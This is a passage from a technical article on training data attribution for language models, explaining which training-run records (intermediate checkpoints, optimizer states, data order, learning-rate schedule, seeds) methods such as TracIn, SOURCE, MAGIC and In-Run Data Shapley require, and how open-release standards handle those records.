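# Training-run artifacts that open releases must include for attribution

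## What a training run consists of and what attribution asks about it

Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behavior of a trained model. If a language model keeps repeating a false claim, attribution is one way to look for the documents that led to it. Researchers also use it to choose and clean training data, and *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence* (Wang, Song et al., 2024) mentions copyright disputes and payment for data as further uses.

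Some attribution methods need only the finished model and its training data. Trajectory-based attribution also needs records of the training run, because it works from the path that the model's weights took during training. Outsiders rarely have these records. In *The Model Openness Framework*, White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) observe that most developers release only a model's architecture and final weights. The developers of the Pythia, OLMo, Amber and BLOOM language model families released more, to different extents, and these differences determine which methods an outsider can run on each model.

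### A run as a chain of updates

A language model is a function with a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. It reads a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The loss is a number that measures how badly those probabilities fit the text that actually followed. The gradient of the loss gives, for each weight, how fast the loss would change if that weight increased slightly.

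Training repeats one operation. The program takes a group of token sequences, the batch, computes the gradient of the loss on it, and moves every weight a short way against its slope. That is one step. The learning rate scales the move, and the learning-rate schedule is the plan for how it changes over the run (typically a short rise, then a long decline). In the plainest version, stochastic gradient descent or SGD, the step from weights $\theta_t$ to weights $\theta_{t+1}$ is

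$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),$$

where $B_t$ is the batch at step $t$, $\eta_t$ the learning rate and $\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$ the gradient of the loss on example $z$. The sequence $\theta_0, \theta_1, \dots, \theta_T$ is the trajectory.

Large language models almost always train with a more elaborate rule, AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, introduced. It keeps two running averages for every weight. In the notation of Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, with $g_t$ for the gradient of the batch:

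$$m_t = (1-\beta_1)\, g_t + \beta_1 m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t = (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2 + \beta_2 v_{t-1}$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^{t+1}}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^{t+1}}$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta_t \left( \lambda\,\theta_t + \frac{\hat m_t}{\varepsilon + \sqrt{\hat v_t}} \right)$$

The average $m$ smooths the gradient over recent steps. The average $v$ tracks the gradient's squared size, and dividing by the square root of $v$ makes updates smaller for weights whose gradients have been large. Both averages start at zero, and the versions with hats correct for that. The small constant $\varepsilon$ prevents division by zero. On the first step, $\hat{m}$ and the square root of $\hat{v}$ are equal in size, so the gradient part of the update moves each weight by about $\eta_0$, however steep its slope.

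The term $\lambda\,\theta_t$ is weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. Loshchilov and Hutter kept it outside the fraction because the older practice added the decay to the gradient, where Adam then divided it by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$, and weights with a history of large gradients decayed less than the rest. In their original algorithm the schedule scales the decay but the base learning rate does not, whereas in the form above the full learning rate multiplies $\lambda$. With a base learning rate of 0.001, the same $\lambda$ therefore gives a decay a thousand times weaker in the form above than in the original, so readers need the code to interpret a published value.

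The two running averages make up the optimizer state. With the defaults in Loshchilov and Hutter's algorithm, $\beta_1 = 0.9$ and $\beta_2 = 0.999$, they cover roughly the last 10 and 1,000 steps, respectively. Someone who has only the weights at step 5,000 and the next batch cannot compute the weights at step 5,001 exactly, because part of the update comes from earlier batches.

"Checkpoint" can mean two different things. A weights checkpoint contains only the weights at one step, which is enough to run the model or compute gradients at that point. A full training state also includes the optimizer state, the position in the schedule, the state of the random number generators and the position in the data, so it is enough to resume the run.

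### What fixes the final weights

Put end to end, the steps amount to one long calculation. Leaving aside the architecture and the loss, which the code for the model and its training defines, the inputs are these:

- the initial weights, which a developer can publish as a file or as a seed (the number that starts a random generator) together with the code that uses it;
- the data order, meaning which token sequences were in the batch at each step, as an explicit list or as the prepared data plus the shuffling code and its seed;
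- the learning-rate schedule, as a formula in a configuration file or as values in a log;
- the optimizer and its settings, here $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $\varepsilon$, $\lambda$ and any rule for cutting down oversized gradients;
- the numerical details, such as the precision of the arithmetic, the software versions and the hardware.

Some training code also makes random choices during the run, such as which parts of the network to switch off at each step. In that case, the list should also include the seed for those choices.

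The numerical details are the least obvious item. Computers round after each addition, so a sum of many numbers depends slightly on the order of the additions, and graphics processors do not always add in the same order. Deng and colleagues class this as "system-level" error. It is present even when someone answers an attribution question by retraining the model. They found it small compared with the other errors, but they measured it on a small image classifier trained for fewer than a hundred steps. That is weak evidence about a language model trained for hundreds of thousands of steps.

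Intermediate checkpoints and optimizer states are not on the list because training produces them. Anyone with all the inputs, the same numerical behavior and enough computing power could regenerate them by replay, which means rerunning training so that it passes through the same weights. The practical reason for publishing them is that few people have enough computing power to do this for a large model. A developer can release or withhold each of these records separately.

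### The question about one example

The classical way to measure an example's effect is leave-one-out, which means deleting the example from the dataset, training again, and comparing the results. This definition works well when the order of the data doesn't affect the result, but for language models it does. Wang and colleagues note that a large model often sees each example just once, and that the order of the data affects how each example changes the final weights.

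They therefore use a narrower quantity, trajectory-specific leave-one-out, which Satoshi Hara and colleagues had introduced in 2019 under the name SGD-influence. Suppose example $z^*$ was in the batch at step $t_s$. Take the weights as they stood at that step and redo the update without $z^*$. Then run all the remaining steps with the same batches and learning rates as before, and write $\theta'_T$ for the final weights of this altered run. For a test example $z^{\text{val}}$,

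$$\text{TSLOO}^{(t_s)}(z^*; z^{\text{val}}) = \ell(\theta'_T, z^{\text{val}}) - \ell(\theta_T, z^{\text{val}}).$$

A positive value means that the loss would have been higher without the example, so the example helped. If the same document came up at two different steps, each occurrence has its own value. Much training code averages over the batch instead of summing. In that case, Deng and colleagues subtract the example's share of the average without rescaling the other examples' shares, so that nothing else in the step changes.

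Methods that use only the final weights, such as influence functions, give two identical examples the same score regardless of when they appeared in the run. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out can give them different scores, but it requires a record of when each example appeared and of the training that followed.

An attribution result reflects one training run, including the random order of its data. It therefore suits questions about a particular model that people are using. It is less suited to judging whether a kind of document tends to be useful in training, since another shuffle might give a different answer.

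### Three steps by hand

A model with a single weight $w$ shows which records the calculation uses. It predicts $wx$ for an input $x$, and the loss on an example $(x, y)$ is $\tfrac12 (wx-y)^2$, so the gradient is $x(wx-y)$. The weight starts at 0. Training takes three SGD steps with one example each, and the learning rate drops before the third. Deleting example A leaves the first batch empty, so the weight stays at 0 after the first step.

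| Step | Example $(x, y)$ | Learning rate | Weight after the step | Weight after the step, without A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A: (1, 2) | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| 1 | B: (1, 3) | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 2 | C: (2, 2) | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |

As a check on one entry, the gradient at step 2 of the full run is $2 \times (2 \times 2.0 - 2) = 4$, so the update gives $2.0 - 0.1 \times 4 = 1.6$.

The test example is $(1, 2)$. Its loss is $\tfrac12(1.6-2)^2 = 0.08$ after the full run and $\tfrac12(1.3-2)^2 = 0.245$ after the run without A. The difference, 0.165, is the trajectory-specific leave-one-out value of A, so including A lowered the test loss. The same procedure gives 0.42 for B, which also lowered the loss, and −0.08 for C, which raised it.

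The calculation used the starting weight, the contents of the three batches, their order, the three learning rates and the update rule. Getting one of them wrong changes the result:

- With a starting weight of 1, the run ends at 1.75 instead of 1.6.
- With a learning rate of 0.5 throughout, it ends at 0.
- With the examples in the order C, B, A and the original learning rates, it ends at 2.45, and the value of A falls from 0.165 to about 0.024.

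In the reversed order A is the same example in the same dataset, with about a seventh of the effect.

For B, the altered run starts from the weight after step 0, which was 1.0. A saved checkpoint would contain that number. Without one, someone has to replay the first step to get it. With AdamW, the altered run would also require the two running averages from that point.

The table also shows why records of later steps matter for an early example. Dropping A leaves the weight 1.0 lower after step 0. Step 1 halves that gap and step 2 multiplies it by 0.6, which leaves 0.3. Both factors depend on the learning rates and inputs of B and C, not on A. Wang and colleagues describe the same effect at full scale, where an early document about quantum computing loses more of its influence on the final model if many similar documents follow it than if few do.

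Rerunning training once for every example would take too much compute for a real model, so practical methods use records of the original run to estimate the altered one.

### Open weights, fully open, and what the standards ask for

"Open weights" has a reasonably settled meaning. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, uses it to mean the release of a network's final weights and biases without the training code or dataset. In the toy example, an open-weights release would be the number 1.6.

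"Fully open" has no agreed definition. Developers use it, or something like it, for releases that add training data, code and usually some checkpoints to the weights. When OLMo came out as "truly open", *Training data access*, a post in the Open Source Initiative's forum, listed the contents as data, code, weights, training logs, evaluation tools and more than 500 checkpoints per model. The list does not include optimizer states or data order. Attribution depends mostly on what White and colleagues call completeness, which is how many components were released, rather than on openness, which for them concerns only the license on each component.

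Two standards specify what a release should contain: the Open Source Initiative's Open Source AI Definition 1.0, which its board approved in October 2024, and the Model Openness Framework, which White and colleagues proposed. The framework now has a formal text, LF AI & Data's *The Model Openness Framework (MOF) Specification* (2024). It sorts releases into Class III (Open Model), Class II (Open Tooling) and Class I (Open Science), which is the most complete. As in internet standards, the framework uses MUST for requirements and SHOULD for recommendations that a developer may set aside for good reason.

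| Record | Open Source AI Definition 1.0 | Model Openness Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Intermediate checkpoints | Suggested: parameters "might include" them | SHOULD in every class; MUST in Class I |
| Final optimizer state | Suggested, in the same sentence | Both SHOULD and MUST, in every class |
| Intermediate optimizer states | No mention | MUST in Class I, "when applicable" |
| Schedule and optimizer settings | Required: training code "including arguments and settings used" | No separate item; training code from Class II up |
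| Data order | No mention | No mention |
| Seeds | No mention by name | No mention by name |

The specification lists the final optimizer state in two consecutive sentences, first among the things that SHOULD accompany the weights and then among those that developers MUST distribute "at a minimum". A developer could therefore defend treating it as either recommended or required. The contradiction is older than the specification, since White and colleagues' paper contains the same two sentences.

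Class I comes closest to what trajectory-based attribution needs. It requires checkpoints and optimizer states from "key intermediate stages of training", along with log files and the datasets. But neither text defines a key stage or specifies how many states to release or how far apart they should be, so two or three would seem to satisfy the wording. The data order might still become public incidentally, since the datasets component covers tokenized data where it exists, and data loaders (the code that feeds batches to the model) are among the supporting tools that developers SHOULD release. *MOT* (Le Hors, 2026), a slide deck on the framework's checking tool, leaves the classes unchanged except that it labels the supporting tools "optional".

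The Open Source Initiative's wording on checkpoints used to be stronger. In draft 0.0.7.1, the model parameters "should include checkpoints from key intermediate stages" and the final optimizer state, where applicable. By version 1.0, "should" had become "might", and the Initiative rates intermediate checkpoints as "Nice to have" in its comparison of open weights with open source AI.

This is more reasonable for the Definition's purpose, which is to let people use, study, modify and share a system, than it is for attribution. The Definition requires enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a "substantially equivalent system". A second run with a different shuffle would probably meet that standard. But it would follow a different trajectory, so trajectory-specific leave-one-out values computed on it would apply to a different model.

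A pass under either standard is therefore weak evidence about a run's records. Developers classify their own releases under the framework, and others can file disputes. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* reports that volunteers checked several models against the Definition during drafting. Pythia, OLMo and Amber passed, and BLOOM would probably pass with different license terms, but the Initiative says these results are not certifications. The checklist from the drafting process has lines for model parameters and training code, but none for checkpoints, optimizer states or data order.

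## What each attribution method reads from the run

How much a missing record matters depends on the method. Some methods work from a handful of saved weights, and others need the contents of every batch. Influence functions need no record of the run at all, which makes them a useful baseline. They estimate how the loss on a test example would change if training gave slightly less weight to a training example $z^*$. Up to a constant factor, the estimate is

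$$\nabla \ell(\theta_T, z^{\text{val}})^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z^*).$$

$H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the training loss. It describes the loss's curvature, or how the gradient changes as the weights change. A language model's Hessian is too large to store, so practical versions approximate it, often with EK-FAC, which uses small matrices for each layer. Everything in the formula comes from the final weights and the training data, but the derivation assumes that training ended at a unique minimum of the loss. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (Bae, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls this assumption unrealistic for neural networks.

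Trajectory-based methods drop that assumption and use records of the run instead.

### TracIn

Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, start from simple bookkeeping. The total fall in a test example's loss over a run is the sum of the changes at each step. If every step used one example, each change could go to the account of the example that caused it:

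$$\text{TracInIdeal}(z, z^{\text{val}}) = \sum_{t:\, z_t = z} \left[\ell(\theta_t, z^{\text{val}}) - \ell(\theta_{t+1}, z^{\text{val}})\right].$$

Real training uses batches, and there is no obvious way to divide one change among the members of a batch. The method therefore approximates the change with gradients, which do divide:

$$\text{TracIn}(z, z^{\text{val}}) = \sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z^{\text{val}}) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z).$$

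If the code averages over the batch, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate divided by the batch size. The product is positive when a step that lowers the loss on $z$ also lowers it on the test example. For a small handwritten-digit classifier, the approximate and actual changes per step had a correlation of 0.978.

This every-step form needs three records: the steps at which training used the example, the weights at those steps, and the learning rates. Pruthi and colleagues considered that impractical for long runs, since it amounts to replaying them. Their practical version, TracInCP, uses $k$ saved checkpoints from steps $t_1, \dots, t_k$:

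$$\text{TracInCP}(z, z^{\text{val}}) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \eta_i\, \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z^{\text{val}}) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_i}, z).$$

TracInCP loads each checkpoint, computes the gradients for the training example and the test example, and adds their dot product, weighted by the learning rate, to a running total. It needs the checkpoints, the text of both examples and, ideally, the learning rate near each checkpoint, but not the step at which the training example appeared. The learning rates may matter little, since weighting all checkpoints equally gave similar results when Pruthi and colleagues used the method to find mislabelled images. That is a fairly coarse test, though, because mislabelled images tend to stand out.

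The derivation assumes that training uses every example exactly once between consecutive checkpoints. That can hold for an image classifier trained for hundreds of passes over its data. It fails for a language model trained in a single pass, because each document falls into only one interval while the formula counts it at every checkpoint. The score then measures, roughly, how much the example would have helped if training had used it at each checkpoint. Someone could compute it even for a document that was never in the training data.

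Pruthi and colleagues suggest that ignoring the order of training examples is in one sense an improvement, because the order would differ in another run. Ignoring it suits questions about the data in general, but not questions about one particular model.

Neither form of TracIn follows an example's effect through later steps, so TracIn is not a leave-one-out estimate even when the order is known. In the one-weight model, every-step TracIn gives 2.0 for A, 1.0 for B and 0 for C, while the leave-one-out values were 0.165, 0.42 and −0.08. TracIn ranks A first because A caused the biggest immediate improvement, and it does not account for the later steps that erased most of that improvement. *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022) also notes that the ideal form assumes plain SGD with one example per batch, which is unrealistic.

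### SOURCE

In the one-weight model, dropping A left a gap in the weight, and the two later steps multiplied that gap by 0.5 and then 0.6. With many weights the gap is a vector, and each later SGD step $k$ multiplies it by the matrix $I - \eta_k H_k$, where $H_k$ is the Hessian of the loss on that step's batch. Unrolling means following the gap through these steps, or equivalently differentiating the final loss back through them.

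SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues introduced, does this in bulk. It cuts the run into $L$ segments and treats the curvature, the gradients and the learning rate as constant within each one. For segment $j$, let $K_j$ be its number of steps, $\bar\eta_j$ its average learning rate, $\bar H_j$ its average Hessian and $\bar g_j$ the average gradient of $z^*$. With $N$ training examples and gradients averaged over the batch,

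$$\bar S_j = \exp(-\bar\eta_j K_j \bar H_j), \qquad \bar r_j = \frac{1}{N}\,(I - \bar S_j)\,\bar H_j^{-1}\, \bar g_j,$$

$$\text{SOURCE}(z^*, z^{\text{val}}) = \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z^{\text{val}})^\top \sum_{j=1}^{L} \bar S_L \cdots \bar S_{j+1}\, \bar r_j.$$

The vector $\bar r_j$ is the gap that removing the example would open during segment $j$, and each $\bar S$ determines how much of that gap remains after a later segment. Later training nearly eliminates the gap in directions of high curvature, where $\bar S$ is close to zero, but leaves most of it in flat directions.

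The computation has four steps:

1. Sort the saved checkpoints into segments. Most of the experiments used six checkpoints in three segments, for early, middle and late training.
2. At every checkpoint, compute the gradient of the training example and an EK-FAC approximation of the Hessian, and average them within each segment.
3. Average the learning-rate schedule over each segment and count its steps.
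4. Combine these with the gradient of the test example at the final weights.

The inputs are therefore a few checkpoints, the learning-rate schedule, the number of steps and the training data. The compute required is about that of an influence function multiplied by the number of checkpoints. For models trained with Adam or AdamW, the inputs also include the factor by which the optimizer scales each weight's gradient, which comes from the optimizer state. A matrix of these factors then multiplies $\bar H_j$ in the exponent.

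SOURCE estimates an example's average effect over the random data orders that training might have used, so it does not need the step at which the example appeared. This is close to, but not the same as, estimating the example's effect in the actual run. Two copies of a document in the same segment get the same score regardless of when each appeared.

A rough record of the data order can still help. When a model trains first on one dataset and then on another, Bae and colleagues score an example from the first by keeping only the term for the first segment, with $N$ set to the size of that dataset. In a single pass over shuffled data, each document also belongs to one segment, but the formula spreads its effect over all of them. A record of each document's segment would presumably allow the same correction.

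### SGD-influence and data value embeddings

Hara, Nitanda and Maehara (2019), in *Data Cleansing for Models Trained with SGD*, keep every step separate. If example $z^*$ was in the batch at step $t_s$, their estimate of its trajectory-specific leave-one-out value is

$$\eta_{t_s}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_T, z^{\text{val}})^\top \left[\prod_{k=t_s+1}^{T-1} (I - \eta_k H_k)\right] \nabla \ell(\theta_{t_s}, z^*),$$

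with the factors for later steps on the left. From right to left, the formula takes the gradient of the example at the moment training used it, carries the resulting gap through all later steps, and converts what is left into a change in the test loss.

For the one-weight model, this gives 0.12 for A, 0.24 for B and −0.16 for C. The ranking now matches the true one, but the sizes are inaccurate because the formula approximates the test loss curve with a straight line.

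At each training step, the algorithm stores the list of examples in the batch, the learning rate and the weights. After training, it goes through the steps in reverse, starting with a vector $u$ equal to the gradient of the test loss at the final weights. At step $t$ it gives each example $z$ in the batch the score $\eta_t\, u \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$, then replaces $u$ with $u - \eta_t H_t u$ and moves to the step before. Computing $H_t u$ does not require storing the Hessian $H_t$. One reverse pass through the steps scores every training example against one test example.

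The data order is essential here because $H_t$ is the curvature on the batch and at the weights from step $t$. Using the wrong batch gives the wrong factor for every earlier example. Using the right batches in the wrong order would usually change the product too, because matrix multiplication depends on order.

Storage is an obstacle. At two bytes per weight, one copy of a billion-weight model takes 2 gigabytes, so keeping a copy for each of 100,000 steps would take 200 terabytes. Bae and colleagues found in 2024 that the largest model anyone had unrolled exactly had 300,000 weights. For larger models, Hara and colleagues considered unrolling only the last epoch, or full pass over the data. That does not help with a language model trained in a single pass, because its last epoch is the whole run.

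Data value embeddings, which Wang and colleagues introduced together with their account of trajectory-specific leave-one-out, reorganize the same formula. For an example $z^*$ in the batch at step $s$, they compute in advance everything that does not involve the test example, and store it as a vector $e_s(z^*)$:

$$e_s(z^*) = \eta_s\,(I - \eta_{T-1} H_{T-1}) \cdots (I - \eta_{s+1} H_{s+1})\, \nabla \ell(\theta_s, z^*).$$

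The score for any test example is the product of this vector and the test gradient at the final weights. Scoring a new test example takes little compute, and researchers don't have to choose the test examples before training.

Write $g_t(z)$ for the gradient $\nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)$. To avoid computing Hessians, the method approximates each $H_t$ by the sum of $g_t(z)\,g_t(z)^\top$ over the batch, a standard approximation for the loss that language models use. The embeddings then follow from one another, starting at the last step and working back:

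$$e_s(z^*) = \eta_s\, g_s(z^*) - \eta_s \sum_{t>s}\, \sum_{z \in B_t} \big(g_t(z) \cdot g_s(z^*)\big)\, e_t(z).$$

The first term is the example's immediate effect. The double sum subtracts what later examples with similar gradients overwrote. If the data order is missing for some batches, the terms for the examples in them drop out of the sum, and earlier examples on the same subjects will tend to look more influential than they were.

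This recursion directly uses each example's gradient at the step that used the example. Wang and colleagues record these gradients in compressed form during training. An outsider would have to recompute them from the weights and batch at each step, so the method requires the same records as SGD-influence. Both methods assume plain SGD. AdamW-influence, the extension to AdamW by Deng and colleagues, also requires the optimizer state at each step.

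### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, ask how one specific model would have turned out with different data, with the starting weights, the data order and everything else about the run fixed. They attach a number $w_i$ to the loss of each training example $i$. A value of 1 means normal training and 0 means that the example is absent. If $f(w)$ is the final test loss that results, the prediction for a changed dataset is

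$$f(w) \approx f(\mathbf{1}) + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i}\,(w_i - 1).$$

MAGIC computes these derivatives exactly, by working back through the real updates. It treats the weights and the optimizer's running averages as a single state $s_t = (\theta_t, m_t, v_t)$, and each training step as a function $h_t$ that turns $s_t$ into $s_{t+1}$. The procedure, called REPLAY, is as follows:

1. Compute $\Delta_T$, the gradient of the test loss with respect to the final state.
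2. For each step $t$ from the last to the first, load the state $s_t$ and the batch $B_t$.
3. Compute $\nabla_w (h_t^\top \Delta_{t+1})$, which is the part of the answer that comes from this step, and add it to the total.
4. Compute $\Delta_t = \nabla_{s_t} (h_t^\top \Delta_{t+1})$, with $\Delta_{t+1}$ held fixed, and go to the step before.

For plain SGD, this gives the same result as SGD-influence with the true Hessians, but it also covers optimizers such as AdamW and does not have to store every state. REPLAY keeps a few states and reruns short stretches of training to recover the others. For a run of $T$ steps, it needs about $T + T \log T$ steps of computation and holds about $\log T$ states at a time. *Bergson*, an open-source attribution library (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026), adds a variant that stores about $\sqrt{T}$ states and whose computation grows only in proportion to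 $T$.

The required inputs are everything that determines the final weights: the starting weights, every batch in order, the learning-rate schedule, the optimizer settings and the numerical details. Saved states are optional, but one full training state from late in the run could serve as a new starting point, which would limit the replay to the steps after it. Examples from before that point would then get no score. Bergson's tool trains the target model itself and saves the states it needs, so using it on somebody else's finished model means repeating that model's training.

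Compute is a serious limit. Each test example requires its own backward pass, which Ilyas and Engstrom estimate takes three to five times as much compute as training the model. For their small image classifier, that came to 15 minutes on one graphics processor. For a large language model, attribution for a single test example would take several times the compute of the original training run.

The method also works only if the result of training varies smoothly with the data weights, which is not the case in many standard training setups. Changing the setup can fix this, but not for a model that has already been trained. Ilyas and Engstrom report that training for a few hundred steps first and treating the result as the starting point is also enough, though the data used in those steps then gets no scores.

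### In-Run Data Shapley

The Shapley value comes from game theory. It divides a total among contributors by averaging what each one adds to every possible group of the others. Applied directly to training data, it would require retraining the model on a vast number of subsets. Wang, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Data Shapley in One Training Run*, avoid this by dividing up each training step separately. For a subset $S$ of the batch at step $t$, they measure the change in test loss if the update had used only $S$:

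$$U^{(t)}(S) = \ell\Big(\theta_t - \eta_t \sum_{z \in S} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z),\; z^{\text{val}}\Big) - \ell(\theta_t, z^{\text{val}}).$$

An example's value is its Shapley share of this quantity, summed over the run. With a first-order approximation, the shares have a simple form:

$$\phi_z = -\sum_{t:\, z \in B_t} \eta_t\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z^{\text{val}}) \cdot \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z).$$

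This is every-step TracIn with the sign reversed, so helpful examples have negative values. A second-order version adds, for each such step,

$$\frac{\eta_t^2}{2}\, \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z)^\top H_t^{\text{val}} \sum_{z' \in B_t} \nabla \ell(\theta_t, z'),$$

where $H_t^{\text{val}}$ is the Hessian of the test loss. The second-order version therefore also depends on which other examples were in the batch.

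On GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, the first-order approximation was generally within 10% of the true change at a step, and the second-order approximation within 4%. These error figures are for single steps, not for the effect of removing an example from the run. In the one-weight model, the second-order values are −1.5 for A, −0.5 for B and 0.08 for C. They exactly match the actual change at each step but still rank A ahead of B.

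The method is designed to run during training, when the weights, the batch and the learning rate are all in memory. Its fastest version adds almost no time, but someone has to choose the test examples before training starts. Testing new examples on a finished model requires replaying the run through the same weights, which takes the same records as MAGIC. This replay takes much less compute than MAGIC's because it only runs forwards and can handle many test examples at once.

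*dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a library that captures each example's gradient from an existing training loop, including OLMo's, without changes to the training code. The developer still has to provide the records needed for the loop to reproduce the original run.

The original formulas assume plain SGD, and *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* (2026) notes that they do not apply directly to Adam. A version that follows Adam's updates also depends on the optimizer state at each step, so a replay would have to regenerate that state.

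### Accuracy on a fine-tuned model

The usual measure of accuracy is the linear datamodeling score, or LDS. The tester retrains the model many times, each time leaving out a different random subset of the training data, and records the loss on a test example, called the query. The attribution method predicts each loss by adding up the scores of the removed examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between the predicted and recorded losses, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

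Quirke and colleagues ran this test on GPT-2 fine-tuned on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning is further training after a model's main training, or pretraining. They used 400 retrained models and averaged over 50 queries. One of the four methods, TrackStar, is an influence function that compresses gradients to save space.

| Method | Where it computes gradients | LDS (with 95% interval) |
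|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every step | 0.983 ± 0.005 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 ± 0.039 |
| EK-FAC influence functions | Final weights | 0.257 ± 0.015 |
| TrackStar | Final weights, compressed gradients | 0.184 ± 0.015 |

Methods that take more information from the run rank higher, and MAGIC scores far above the rest. That gap shouldn't be credited entirely to the records, because SOURCE also approximates the curvature and estimates an average over data orders, whereas MAGIC predicts the outcome for one fixed order. Bergson's trainer can remove examples without changing the order or the batches. If the 400 models were trained this way, as the setup suggests, the test measures exactly what MAGIC computes. TrackStar and EK-FAC both use the final weights, so compression probably explains much of why TrackStar scores lower.

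An experiment by Bae and colleagues shows that more records do not guarantee better results. On a dataset of clothing images, SOURCE reached an LDS of 0.46 with six checkpoints, against 0.30 for influence functions and 0.20 for TracIn. HYDRA, a 2021 method, uses the weights from every step but reached only 0.16. It sets the curvature to zero, so it could not account for what later training erased.

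MAGIC's result also holds in other fine-tuning runs. Ilyas and Engstrom report 0.97 for Gemma-2B, a model with about two billion weights, when they removed 1% of the data, while the older methods did no better than chance. Accuracy fell as they removed more data, because MAGIC predicts a linear effect and the true effect is not linear. In a different test, Quirke and colleagues fine-tuned a seven-billion-weight model on biosecurity text and used MAGIC to identify the most influential 10% of tokens. Retraining without those tokens raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. In both cases, training changed only a small set of added weights (a technique called LoRA), which makes attribution easier than in full training.

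### Why pretraining may be different

All these language model results come from fine-tuning, and there is reason to doubt they carry over to pretraining. Pretraining runs are far longer and usually have higher learning rates, and Deng and colleagues found that the error of unrolling grows with both.

Fine-tuning also starts from trained weights, while pretraining starts from random ones. Ilyas and Engstrom use a few hundred steps of training to make a run smooth, and every fine-tuning run has, in effect, already had those steps. Attribution for a pretraining run has to either include the rough early steps or leave out the earliest data.

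SOURCE has a related problem because it treats gradients and curvature as constant over a third of the run. Bae and colleagues warn that both may change drastically while a large model pretrains, so this may be a poor approximation. Dividing the run into more segments would help, but only if the developer saved enough checkpoints.

Influence also seems to vary more over pretraining than over fine-tuning. Wang and colleagues trained a 410-million-parameter Pythia model on 1% of its usual data. Average influence was high very briefly at the start, stayed low for a long time, and then rose gradually towards the end. Fine-tuning skips the initial high-influence phase.

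This is hard to check with the LDS because doing so would require pretraining a model hundreds of times. For models too large to retrain, Bergson instead tests how well attribution retrieves training text that logically entails a given fact. The test provides some evidence of relevance, but it does not measure how the model would change if that text were left out of training.

The figure of 0.983 is therefore best taken as evidence of what complete records allow in a short, smooth run. The order of the methods might change in pretraining. If small changes to the data greatly alter a long run, an exact derivative could poorly predict the effects of removing data, and the averaging in SOURCE might become an advantage. The case for publishing complete records holds either way, because nobody can test the more demanding methods without them.

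### Methods and the records they need

The table applies to a model trained with AdamW. "For replay" marks records needed only because no one stored the weights from every step. "Improves accuracy" under optimizer states means a version of the method can use these states to follow AdamW more closely.

| Method | Weights from during the run | Optimizer states | Learning-rate schedule | Data order | Starting weights or seeds |
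|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC influence functions | Unused | Unused | Unused | Unused | Unused |
| TrackStar | Unused | Improves accuracy (final state only) | Unused | Unused | Unused |
| TracIn, checkpoint form | Required, a few steps | Unused | Improves accuracy, perhaps slightly | Unused | Unused |
| SOURCE | Required, a few steps | Improves accuracy | Required | Unused within a segment | Unused |
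| TracIn, every-step form | Required, each step that used the example | Improves accuracy | Required | Required | Required for replay |
| In-Run Data Shapley | Required, every step | Improves accuracy | Required | Required | Required for replay |
| SGD-influence and data value embeddings | Required, every step | Improves accuracy | Required | Required | Required for replay |
| MAGIC | Required, every step | Required, every step | Required | Required | Required for replay |

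## Checkpoints saved along the way

Developers are unlikely to publish the weights from every step of a large run, so what an analyst can do depends on how many steps they saved and what each saved copy contains.

### Looking at a step and continuing from it

An analyst can use the final weights to compute how training on an example would change the finished model. A weights checkpoint from step 50,000 shows how the same example would have changed the model at that point, which may be quite different. Analysts can also run the model at several checkpoints to see roughly when it learned something, or subtract one checkpoint from the next to get the sum of the updates in between. Checkpoint TracIn and SOURCE compute their gradients at saved checkpoints. Quirke and colleagues note that for models such as Llama and Qwen, whose developers released only final weights, unrolling methods can cover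 only fine-tuning that analysts do themselves.

Nobody can recover the earlier weights by running training in reverse from the final ones. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2025) considered this and decided against it in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent*, which introduced REPLAY. Even plain SGD is not reversible in general, and reversible methods have rounding problems in practice.

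Continuing an AdamW run from a checkpoint requires the optimizer's two running averages as well as the weights. The precision of the saved weights also matters. Large models usually train in mixed precision, which *ZeRO* (Rajbhandari, Rasley and colleagues, 2019) describes in detail. The program computes gradients with 16-bit weights but applies the updates to a 32-bit copy, because many updates are too small to register at 16 bits. If a checkpoint contains only the 16-bit weights, anyone resuming from it starts from rounded numbers.

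Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026), in *MathaMAGICal*, give an example of what resuming a run requires. A time limit on their computing platform stopped a run at step 88,788 of 91,553. They restored the weights, the optimizer state, the position in the data and the state of the random number generator, and completed the run deterministically. Most of the delay came from rebuilding the tokenized dataset, which took over two hours, while the remaining training took 0.7 hours.

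*LLM360* (Liu, Qiao and colleagues, 2023) points out that developers save checkpoints mainly to recover from faults. They therefore tend to have full training states already, and publishing them requires storage and bandwidth but no extra training.

### Movement toward the final weights

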